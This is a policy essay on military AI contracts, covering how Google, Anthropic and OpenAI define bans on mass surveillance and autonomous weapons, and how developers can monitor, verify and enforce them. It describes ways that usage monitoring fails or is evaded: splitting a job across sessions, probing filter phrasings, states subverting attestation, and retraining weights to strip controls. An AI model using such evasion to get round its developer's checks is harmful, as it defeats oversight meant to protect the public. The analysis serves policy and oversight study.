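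The reports contain no definition of either noun. The phrase "including target selection" widens the weapons category to include software that chooses a target for someone else to shoot. That would be a real gain if the verb were "shall". The Information reported during the negotiations that Google proposed the language on surveillance and weapons. This could count against the company, because courts sometimes read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it.

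Even if a court treated the sentence as a promise, the no-veto clause would leave its interpretation to the Pentagon during an operation. The clause covers only "lawful" decisions, so Google has not given up any right to object to unlawful ones, but the government's lawyers judge at the time which decisions are lawful.

The safety settings are the least conspicuous of these terms but may matter most in practice. To build a filter that blocks requests to track people, engineers have to decide which requests count as tracking, so the filter contains a working definition. A customer that can have the filter adjusted can change that definition without renegotiating the contract. Bullock told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that he reads Google's terms as obliging it to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something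 lawful. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Nolan that on the available evidence Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Bullock agreed that it was more permissive but said the unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract may undermine OpenAI's assurances.

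### Google's defence

Google told the Washington Examiner that it provides access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms", which it considers "a responsible approach to supporting national security". It said it helps in areas including logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and fleet maintenance. It also said it remained committed to a "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Nolan adds that Google can also argue that several other companies have accepted "any lawful purpose", and that refusing could bring serious legal and business risks.

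This position is coherent, since companies that sell general-purpose software don't usually tell buyers how to use it, and few people expect them to. But it means that Google's public commitment describes how the company hopes its customer will use the software, and readers could easily mistake that for a condition of sale.

Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the agreement, attacks a different part of the defence. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that the company judges a project by whether "the benefits substantially outweigh the harms". Turner asks how Google can apply that test to a general licence when it doesn't know which lawful purposes the Pentagon has in mind. More than 600 employees had made a similar point in a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, writing that on classified work, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge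 or the power to stop them".

Turner reports, in Google's favour, that the company apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. So Google's own judgement can have an effect when a contract has a visible purpose, but the classified agreement covers so many purposes that a review would have little to examine.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic tried to keep the power to define the prohibited terms for itself, at least for two uses. In the February statement, Amodei gives a short but usable description of fully autonomous weapons as ones that leave no human in the loop and automate both the choice of targets and the attack. He gives no comparable definition of mass domestic surveillance, only the example of purchased data. Powerful AI can assemble purchased records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations into "a comprehensive picture of any person's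 life", automatically and on a huge scale.

Anthropic gives different reasons for its two exceptions in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It says that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. The weapons exception could therefore lapse as models improve. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports that Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until 2025, criticized Amodei for leaving open the possibility of weapons without human oversight once the technology is good enough. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it did not set a threshold in its statement or specify who would decide that a model had reached it. The surveillance exception would not lapse in this way, because better models would make the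 problem worse.

Anthropic's public statements don't specify who would interpret the exceptions either. Tillipman writes that Anthropic reportedly wanted to retain the power to enforce them. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published in March, Amodei (2026) insisted that private companies have no role in operational decisions and that the exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". This works when it is clear which area a use belongs to. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether a particular operation falls within the exception, which is very close to an operational decision.

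In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official said that there was considerable grey area around both prohibited categories, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block something. Another official made a similar complaint in Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, saying, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." The official quoted by Axios also claimed that, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters.

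### How the negotiation over wording failed

On 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told CBS News that the department would "put it in writing that we're specifically acknowledging" the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans. Acknowledging those laws would not prohibit anything they don't already prohibit. Anthropic's spokesperson told CBS News that the Pentagon had paired its compromise language with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

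According to Atlantic reporting summarised by The Decoder, the Pentagon's drafts repeatedly softened its commitments with phrases like "as appropriate". A promise to keep a human in the loop "as appropriate" lets the department decide when to do so. On the morning of the deadline, Anthropic learned that the Pentagon was willing to remove these phrases.

Removing them did not produce a deal, because the two sides still disagreed about bulk data on Americans. Michael pushed for permission to collect and process commercial data such as location records and browsing histories, according to the New York Times. The Atlantic also listed chatbot queries and credit card transactions. Anthropic countered by offering to let the National Security Agency use its technology on classified material gathered under FISA, the foreign intelligence statute, if the Pentagon gave a legally binding guarantee that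 unclassified commercial data on Americans was off limits. The Pentagon refused.

Most of this comes from anonymous sources, but Michael's own account agrees on the main point. In a podcast quoted in The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, he complained that Anthropic didn't want the department to "bulk collect public information on people" with its system. This explanation of the dispute is probably right, since both sides give it despite being bitterly opposed.

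The two sides may have been only a few words from agreement. On 4 March, five days after the Pentagon announced its measures against Anthropic, Michael wrote in an email that "we are very close here" on the language. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic later filed the email in court. But a few words can be the whole disagreement if they determine whether the restriction covers purchased data.

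### Is it surveillance to analyse purchased location data?

Suppose a military command buys a year of phone-location records for San Antonio, Texas, from a data broker. The command uses a model to score each phone by how often it stayed near the fence of a base. The model then uses another purchased file to match the two hundred highest-scoring phones to names, and writes a paragraph about each person's habits. None of these people were under suspicion beforehand.

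Nolan reports that legal experts consider this lawful at present. Whether a ban on mass surveillance covers it depends on how the ban defines the term. One of the more careful definitions is in Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a model policy written in the hope that Google would adopt it. The policy forbids using bulk data to create individual profiles or risk scores of people not already identified, on particular facts, as subjects of investigation. It counts purchased data as bulk data, and it applies even if the agency doesn't call what it did "collection".

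| Definition of the forbidden surveillance | Does it cover the San Antonio project? | What someone still has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever existing surveillance law forbids (the Pentagon's offer) | No, if the experts are right that the project is lawful | The law |
| "Domestic mass surveillance", undefined (Google's reported terms) | The Pentagon decides, and a "yes" would probably not mean a breach | Nearly everything |
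| A comprehensive picture of people's lives, assembled automatically at scale (Amodei's description) | Probably, though the scores alone might not be enough | How much detail is "comprehensive" |
| Any use of unclassified commercial data on Americans (Anthropic's reported counter-offer) | Yes | Which data is commercial, and whose it is |
| Individual profiles from bulk data, without prior grounds (Turner) | Yes | Whether the grounds existed beforehand |

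The counter-offer is the easiest to apply because it depends on where the data came from, so nobody has to decide what surveillance is. But as reported, it would forbid the command from even counting how many phones passed the fence each hour, if the command only wanted the count so that it could move a noisy training exercise. Turner's definition would allow this because it exempts aggregate statistics that identify nobody. Someone would then have to check whether the output really is aggregate, and Turner treats even a list of identified people as individual output.

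All but one of these definitions protect no one if the phones are in Monterrey, Mexico, instead of San Antonio. Amodei expressly supports lawful foreign intelligence work. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* points out that the United States has accepted no binding, enforceable international commitment limiting AI-enabled mass surveillance, so the word "domestic" leaves out most of the world's population. The exception is Turner's framework, which applies its basic ban on untargeted profiling to everyone and gives extra protection to people in the United States and Americans abroad.

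### What makes a weapon autonomous?

"Autonomous weapons," the other disputed term, is no clearer. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what it means, and that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed the disagreement. Under the department's Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if an operator only has to switch it on, after which it can choose and attack targets by itself. That remains true if a supervisor can call off an attack. Amodei's definition seems narrower, because such a supervisor is arguably still in the loop. Anthropic's ban may therefore leave out some weapons that the Pentagon calls autonomous.

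Anthropic's demands went further than the US directive on autonomous weapons. The directive regulates these weapons without banning them, and a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to launch one that then picks its own targets. Anthropic wanted to exclude that use altogether. The Decoder reports Shoker's view that the demands essentially match existing US rules because of the directive's standard of human judgment, but this overstates the similarity.

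Much of the 2026 debate is about weapons that barely keep a human in the loop. Suppose a model proposes 600 targets in an hour and one officer approves or rejects each of them, which leaves six seconds per target. This is not a fully autonomous weapon under Amodei's definition, and the department's definition probably doesn't cover it either. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule", because without at least a few seconds to think the operator "can collapse into a rubber-stamping function", as Axios reports. Six seconds would satisfy a bare five-second minimum but would almost certainly fail Turner's test, which requires an identifiable person to form an independent judgement about each engagement and rules out systems that work too fast for genuine evaluation.

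An auditor can check a limit in seconds against a log. But such a limit would also cover defensive systems that must shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person can react. Turner's framework exempts these systems, and any workable limit in seconds would have to do the same.

The parties also disagreed about what counts as part of a weapon. One proposal during the negotiations was to keep the model in the cloud, outside the weapon itself. OpenAI relies on this arrangement to argue that its contract rules out autonomous weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considered the idea and rejected it because drones can connect to distant data centres and the military is moving computing power closer to combat. Anthropic's argument is stronger, because if the model chooses the target, the server's location makes little difference to the people there.

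### Who should write the definitions?

Michael argues that voters have already chosen who makes these rules. In February, he said the country has plenty of regulations on autonomy and "a robust set of laws about surveillance" that went through the democratic process, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" on which it makes operational decisions, Common Dreams reports. Most voters have no say in who runs Anthropic, though they can remove a president.

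This argument is persuasive about decisions in the middle of an operation, when an officer can't wait for a supplier's opinion. According to Tillipman, OpenAI's structure appealed to the government partly because it removed the risk of a vendor disabling the system mid-operation. The argument is less persuasive about definitions, which the parties can settle before anyone uses the system. Michael's point about democracy also fits surveillance better than weapons, because Congress passed the surveillance statutes, while the Pentagon wrote its own directive on autonomous weapons.

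One reply is that Congress has not dealt with the new uses. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "Congress's job" and reports his view that neither the courts' interpretation of the Fourth Amendment nor the statutes have caught up with the technology. It also reports that the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024. The bill would have restricted government purchases of personal data, but the Senate did not act on it. Michael could answer that this, too, was the democratic process at work. But Congress has hardly endorsed a practice that the House voted to restrict, and even a clear endorsement would not oblige a private company to help.

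The other reply is that a seller may decline terms. On this view, Anthropic was no more setting military policy than a printer who turns down a job is setting editorial policy. Amodei accepted that the department could choose other contractors. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the solution to such a disagreement was "to cancel the contract" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but the Pentagon went well beyond that.

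The printer comparison works only if the customer can go to another printer. A senior official admitted to Axios in February that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work. Eight months later, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. The harder a supplier is to replace, the more its refusal works like a rule for the military. That supports the Pentagon's complaint about private power, but the Pentagon created much of the dependence by outsourcing the work.

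Several critics don't want either side to have this discretion. The digital rights group EFF argued in March that people's privacy should not depend on the decisions of a few powerful people. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions, because procurement contracts were never meant to. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee military AI, to restore democratic control. That would weaken the vendors, but the Pentagon would still interpret its own limits unless Congress or a court could overrule it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, doesn't trust the companies to judge the risks of their own products. She told Biddle that letting them arbitrate life-or-death matters is a "subversion of democratic processes", and she would rely on independent assessment.

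Turner's framework would divide the powers until Congress acts, with the company writing the definitions and the military keeping control of its operations. For targeting systems, the military would have to disclose its legal analysis, and a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would verify compliance. A review body inside the company would interpret doubtful cases, with a presumption that the weapons standard covers them. The plan still relies heavily on the company, since six of the body's seven members would be company staff. The chief executive could also override the body's findings, although employees would learn how often that happened. Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who referred it to two senior policy staff. By Turner's account, they never evaluated it, and a few weeks later Google signed the "should not" wording.

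## Who can check whether a restriction is being kept

Turner's framework leaves part of the checking to a neutral auditor, who would have plenty to check even if the parties agreed on every definition. Suppose a hospital licenses a model under a clause that forbids letting it decide which patients go home, and everyone agrees on what this means. When the hospital runs short of beds, a manager has the model rank three hundred inpatients by how soon they could leave, and by evening the doctors have discharged the top forty. The hospital kept to the clause if the doctors examined those patients before discharging them, but broke it if they just signed the forms. The developer can't tell which happened from its log, which contains the same prompt and list either way.

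### What a verifier needs

Anyone checking whether a restriction is being kept needs to see the inputs and outputs, including the list, and to know the purpose, which here means what the doctors did with it. They also need to be independent of the user. The hospital's compliance officer may see everything, but she isn't independent, because the manager's boss decides whether she keeps her job. Finally, they need to be free to tell someone who can act on the finding. A nurse who watched the doctors sign forty forms without leaving the office knows more than the developer could learn from any log, but she can't tell the developer if her contract forbids her to discuss patients with outsiders.

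It is hard to find one person who knows the purpose of a use and is also independent, because those who know the purpose are nearly always insiders, and insiders are seldom independent. Secrecy makes this harder. On classified work, people need a security clearance from the government to learn the purpose, and the government can prosecute them for passing on what they learned.

### Why a single prompt reveals so little

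Some restrictions concern what the model produces, such as a ban on malware. A developer that can read the outputs has a fair chance of recognising a breach of that ban. The restrictions in the Pentagon dispute mostly concern what people do with the output. "Translate these forty voice messages and list every place and time the speakers mention" could come from a rescue team after an earthquake or from officers choosing where to bomb. Knowing that the account belongs to an air force helps only partly, because air forces also run rescues.

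Users can also split a job across sessions. If an analyst does this with the San Antonio project, the session that scores the phones contains only device numbers and coordinates, which could just as easily belong to delivery vans. The analyst might then match the phones to names in an ordinary database that the developer never sees. Only the last session looks like surveillance, and it consists of a few requests to summarise notes about one person.

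The volume of use also makes checking difficult. The Pentagon said in a press release, quoted by Warren (2026), that more than 1.3 million of its employees had written "tens of millions of prompts" and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. Suppose the true figure is thirty million prompts, or about 200,000 a day, and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand. That makes 200 false alarms a day. If real breaches happen once a week and the classifier catches all of them, reviewers will still go through about 1,400 false alarms for each real one. For many of these, they would have to find out what the user was trying to do, usually by asking.

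### What the developer can see under each form of delivery

A developer's view of all this depends on where the model runs and who runs it:

| Form of delivery | What the developer can see | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cloud | Prompts, outputs, accounts and volumes, unless it has promised not to look | What happens to an output afterwards |
| The customer's classified network | Whatever access it negotiated, which may be none | Possibly everything |
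| An integrator's product | What the integrator passes on | Who the end users are and what the product does with the output |
| A device | Nothing, unless the device reports back | Everything the device doesn't report |
| Downloadable weights | Download counts, and outputs that users publish | Who runs the model, why, and whether they have retrained it |

Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models on the classified network, it has no visibility into them and no technical ability or "kill switch" to control them. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* describes the same filing as a rebuttal of the government's case for treating the company as a risk, so Anthropic had a reason to play down its control. But the admission is also awkward for Anthropic,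 because without visibility it could not have checked whether the Pentagon was respecting its two exceptions. According to Biddle, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, he said he did not know.

Anthropic also pointed out in the filing that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Anthropic, however, can't check how the Pentagon uses them.

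An integrator adds another company to the chain. If an analyst uses Claude inside Palantir's software, Palantir may know which screen the analyst was on and which data the software fetched, while Anthropic may have to ask. Even a very large supplier can't see how its software is used on devices or on customers' own servers. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged this about its work for the Israeli Ministry of Defense and said it also could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply.

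Better technology would help with only part of this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems while people are using them. At least one commercial provider already runs the basic technology for fifteen of them, but Ansari rates none as adequate against a capable state that deploys the model itself. Such a state controls the machines, so it can misreport which model is running or subvert attestation, which uses hardware to verify what software is running. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also assumes that a big commercial provider serves the model, so the ratings are probably too generous for models run elsewhere.

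### Open models: many licences, no way to track use

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without telling the developer. Developers who still want to forbid some uses put the restrictions in the licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Of 1.7 million model repositories, almost 650,000 had a licence, and about 12.1% of those, or nearly 80,000, had one that restricts how people may use the model. The restricted models include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and some of DeepSeek's models.

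McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where developers could assemble a licence from ten mandatory clauses and any of fifteen optional ones. Users created 308 licences over fourteen months. Bans on deception, lawbreaking and malware were the most popular. Few users chose clauses about death or bodily harm, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing either.

These figures show that developers want restrictions, but not whether anyone obeys them, because a licence that every user ignores counts the same as one that every user respects. McDuff and colleagues accept this, and call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Automated scanners can detect licensed code inside another product, but they are much worse at detecting how people use that product. A scanner might find Llama in a debt collector's software, but it would not show whether the firm uses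 Llama to draft polite reminders or to harass debtors with repeated threats.

They suggest several partial solutions: fingerprinting that could identify the model behind a product, watermarks that could leave a statistical trace in its output, and a public forum that could collect complaints. These would work best when the output of the forbidden use is public. If somebody floods a town with invented news stories, anyone can read them, and a watermark could connect them to a model. None of these solutions would help with a police force that runs a model over its own files and publishes nothing.

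A developer could also make the model bad at forbidden tasks, so that there is less to track. But people who hold the weights can retrain them, and Ansari finds that retraining removes the controls inside the model, although a platform's outside controls can survive. Large companies have lawyers who read the licences, and most people have no wish to do what the licences forbid. Most users may therefore comply, but the developer has no means of finding out whether they do.

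### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Checking a restriction can be very hard even in the supplier's own cloud, where it should be easiest, as Microsoft found in 2025. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. One customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the American NSA.

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with The Guardian and the Israeli outlet Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Several sources said the aim was to store "a million calls an hour". Leaked documents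 suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza.

Microsoft had already investigated its work for the ministry once. In May, after interviewing dozens of employees and hiring an outside firm, it announced that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. The journalists' August report, which relied on leaked internal Microsoft documents and eleven sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence, made what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations". Microsoft then opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling, and seven weeks after the report appeared it cut off some of the unit's services.

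Even in the second review, nobody from Microsoft or Covington examined the recordings. Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers instead used Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, emails and internal messages. There they found evidence of the ministry's consumption of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services, which supported parts of the reporting. Such records can give a supplier good reason to ask what a customer is storing, for example when the storage bill is large enough for a whole population's phone calls.

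By Smith's account, the main obstacle was Microsoft's promise to protect its customers' privacy. The promise is reasonable, since few banks or hospitals would use a cloud whose owner opened their files in response to a newspaper's accusation. Ansari makes a related point about AI, that checking individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that checking training runs does not. But Microsoft's promise prevented it from enforcing its surveillance ban on its own, as Smith more or less conceded when he thanked The Guardian, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

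Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work. Many other agreements with the ministry also continued, including Office and Windows licences, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. There are few other ways to check compliance if nobody else may open the files. The Israeli military's public account did not help, because it said that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's records.

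What Microsoft's employees knew about the surveillance is still disputed. An internal document described daily contact between its engineers and the unit, and a source said some of the engineers had served in it. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that staff at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft says it was not aware of the surveillance. Both accounts could be true if the subsidiary's staff guessed and didn't tell headquarters. The Decoder cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether the subsidiary had been open enough about the ministry's use. The subsidiary's head and several managers have since left. In its published summary, Microsoft doesn't mention the departures but promises a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances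 in some foreign markets.

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the business and human rights institute IHRB, attributes Microsoft's action to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than to staff criticism or whistleblowing. This is a little unfair to the staff. The journalists had Microsoft sources and leaked Microsoft documents, so insiders did report what they knew, but to the press. Microsoft has since opened an anonymous channel for such concerns. It may catch some cases earlier, but the reports will go to a company that in 2023 expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

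It is hard to see who besides the supplier, Microsoft, would have done the checking. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, argues that Unit 8200 had strong incentives to expand its surveillance after it failed to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023, so nobody should assume that the security establishment's internal checks would work. Berger adds that courts in many democracies tend to defer to the government on national security. Microsoft took about three years to notice, counting from 2022, when the storage reportedly began.

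### Can OpenAI "independently verify" its limits?

OpenAI promises far more than Microsoft did. It says its arrangements with the Pentagon "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". To do this, OpenAI provides the model only through the cloud, runs and updates its own classifiers, and has cleared staff "in the loop". It says other labs instead relied mainly on usage policies.

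Cloud delivery makes monitoring possible because requests have to pass through a system with OpenAI's controls on it, whereas a model on a drone could run for months without contacting anyone. But a company can host data without knowing what it is, as Microsoft did with the recordings on its own servers. OpenAI doesn't explain how much of the classified traffic its staff may read, how long anyone keeps the logs, or whether a flagged conversation can reach the company's management.

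The classifiers should catch blatant requests, such as one for profiles of five hundred named Americans. They may also catch bulk surveillance, which usually takes many similar requests, because the repetition may stand out even if each request looks harmless. The ability to update them matters because users learn which phrasings get through. But the contract's surveillance limit depends partly on facts that may not appear in the text they classify. A table of phone locations may not show whether the owners are American, whether the government bought the data or had a warrant for it, or whether the analyst is tracking these people intentionally.

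Restrictions on weapons use are even harder to check. Suppose the model receives reports from surveillance drones and returns a list of vehicles with coordinates, ranked by how likely each is to be a missile launcher. In one command post, an officer studies the list for ten minutes and rejects most of it. In another, a program sends the top-ranked coordinates to a munition already in the air. The model's input and output are the same in both cases, so a classifier that sees only those can't tell them apart. To do that, someone would need to see the weapon system's records or be in the command post.

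OpenAI argues that cloud delivery rules out autonomous weapons. Even if that is right, it is only a reason to think a breach won't happen, not a way to find out whether one has.

Cleared staff could in principle fill the gap, because they may know what the list is for. The contract allows OpenAI to place engineers in combatant commands, where they could observe far more than a classifier can detect. The original 2025 agreements with all four companies also allowed for "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats", according to Biddle, so the developers may know more about the military's purposes than their public statements suggest. But those briefings were meant to help the companies develop and release technology, and did not mention checking compliance. OpenAI describes the engineers as "helping the government" and says the safety researchers will help improve its systems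 over time, neither of which is an inspector's job. An engineer who has spent a year getting a targeting tool to work will find it hard to report the tool, and may never see other projects nearby.

The Unit 8200 case is also discouraging, because Microsoft's engineers were in daily contact with the customer and, by Microsoft's account, headquarters still didn't know how the customer was using its services. OpenAI could do better if its cleared researchers had the right to inspect any project and a cleared superior outside sales to report to. It has not said publicly that they have either.

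Six months without a flag from the classifiers would also not verify that the Pentagon had kept to the limits, because the classifiers may have missed breaches. Cleared testers could measure how often that happens by sending disguised forbidden requests through the live system and counting how many get through, but OpenAI's statement contains no such figure. The company's arrangements probably do give it a real chance of noticing careless or large-scale misuse, which is more than Anthropic says it had. They are most useful when the Pentagon wants to comply but some of its staff don't, and would be much weaker if the department itself wanted to hide a use. They cannot rule out that someone has connected the model's output to a weapon.

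### Outsiders cannot confirm even the text

Members of the public cannot see how the AI is used, so they could check, at most, what the parties agreed to. The best evidence so far is more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit and Biddle reported on in September 2026.

The blacked-out "System Oversight" section is the part of OpenAI's February agreement most relevant to verification. It might give OpenAI the access it needs to back up its claim, or it might leave oversight to the Pentagon. Some of the redaction may be justified, because describing what the monitors look for would help people evade them. But the government could probably disclose who does the monitoring and whom they report to without revealing what they look for.

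The released xAI and Google papers have no such section, which may mean that those companies negotiated less. This is weak evidence, because the proper comparison would be with their agreements for classified networks, which the government had not yet handed over when Biddle wrote.

Even an official copy of a contract may not settle what the parties signed, as the dispute over "minimal refusal rates" shows. A contract version labelled P00003 defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that have minimal refusal rates, which Heidy Khlaaf thinks probably means "little or no safeguards". The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. It also received a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003.

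OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. A Pentagon spokesman said it "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That statement is narrower than OpenAI's denial because it does not cover earlier contracts. The government's lawyer backtracked on the first confirmation and promised the correct document, but gave no definite date.

Outsiders have no way to confirm the denials. The February agreement has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out its entire text. When The Intercept asked for the correct version, neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI provided it. The denials may well be accurate, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file and OpenAI had publicly committed to keeping its safeguards.

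Congress was not much better able to check. In July, two months after the Pentagon announced eight agreements for classified networks, Senator Warren asked the Secretary of Defense for their full terms and any changes proposed during the negotiations. She could not tell whether the clauses OpenAI had published were still in force, and asked whether its contract had the same language on 1 May as on 28 February.

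## What follows when a restriction is broken

Catching a breach is useful only if someone can then act on it. Suppose a letting agent has a chatbot guess from applicants' messages which of them are pregnant, and turns those applicants away. The developer's usage policy forbids this. If the model refuses the request, nobody loses a flat because of its guesses. Suspending the agent's account in June does little for applicants turned away between January and May, who have already gone elsewhere, and a lawsuit the following year will help them even less.

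### Four remedies, from earliest to latest

| Remedy | When it takes effect | Who can usually invoke it | Harm it comes too late to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the use | During the request | Whoever controls the model's training and filters | None, if the block works |
| Suspending access | Hours to months after someone notices | Whoever runs the servers or the accounts | Every use before the suspension |
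| Terminating the contract | At the end of any notice period | Either party, if the contract or the law allows it | The same, plus uses during the notice period |
| Claiming money | Months or years later | A party to the contract that can prove a loss | All of it |

Suspension is the usual remedy against ordinary customers because the developer doesn't need a judge's permission. It can also be partial, as when Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's services. Termination ends the customer's legitimate uses along with the forbidden one, and the developer loses the revenue from that customer, so developers have a reason to put it off.

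The rejected applicants can't use any of these remedies. They have no contract with the developer, and courts generally let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right, which many commercial contracts expressly rule out. The usage policy only gives them somebody to complain to. They may be able to sue the agent for discrimination, but that wouldn't depend on the policy.

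### When does a remedy deter?

A customer who weighs only costs and benefits will keep to a restriction if

p × q × C > G,

where p is the chance that someone able to act detects the breach, q is the chance that they then impose a remedy, C is what the remedy costs the customer, and G is what the customer gains from the breach. The numbers in the next two examples are invented.

A marketing agency could earn $40,000 by having a model write fake hotel reviews. The developer has a 30% chance of noticing and an 80% chance of suspending the agency if it does. Suspension would cost the agency $200,000, because it has built its tools around this model. The expected cost is 0.3 × 0.8 × $200,000 = $48,000, which is just enough to deter the agency. But if the agency can open a new account under another name the same day, suspension might cost it only $2,000. The expected cost is then $480, which is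 too little to deter it.

Suppose a military intelligence office wants to profile Americans from purchased data, which would save it $5 million in analysts' time. The office works on a closed network, so the chance of detection is 5%. The developer is reluctant to confront its largest customer, so the chance of a remedy after detection is 10%. Losing the model would cost the office $10 million. The expected cost of breaking the restriction is therefore 0.05 × 0.1 × $10 million = $50,000, or 1% of the gain. If detection were certain, the expected cost would still be only $1 million, and the threat would deter the office only if the chance of a remedy exceeded 50%.

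Blocking reduces the gain from breaking the restriction. If a filter reliably stops the profiling, that gain is zero and the developer doesn't need to threaten a penalty.

The formula leaves out several things. Many people follow rules without calculating whether to break them. The person who decides to break a restriction may also not bear the consequences, especially in government, where damages come out of public funds and the officer responsible may have moved to another post. But the risk to their career may deter that officer more than the risk of losing a contract deters the department. The value of q also depends on how much the developer stands to lose by enforcing the restriction, and the Anthropic dispute has changed most suppliers' idea of how large that loss can be.

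### Complaining about the customer when it is the US government

Suppose a developer sells a model directly to the Army under the standard federal procurement rules, with a clause that bans face recognition of protesters. On Monday the Army uses the model to identify people at a march. The developer's options are roughly as follows:

1. It complains to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the Army. As Tillipman explains, it must typically keep performing in the meantime. If it switches the model off and later turns out to be wrong about the clause, the Army can treat it as the party in default.
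2. It files a formal claim under the Contract Disputes Act, the 1978 statute that governs disputes over most federal contracts. The contracting officer decides the claim first, so the customer's own employee gives the first ruling.
3. It appeals to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims, which can take months or years.
4. If it wins, it usually gets money.

Suing for breach offers the developer limited help. Contract damages compensate for a loss, and the Army has paid this developer in full. The developer may have lost some reputation, but that is hard to price. The protesters lost more, but they aren't parties to the contract. Courts also generally can't order the federal government to perform a contract, so the developer can't count on an injunction to prevent another breach at the next march.

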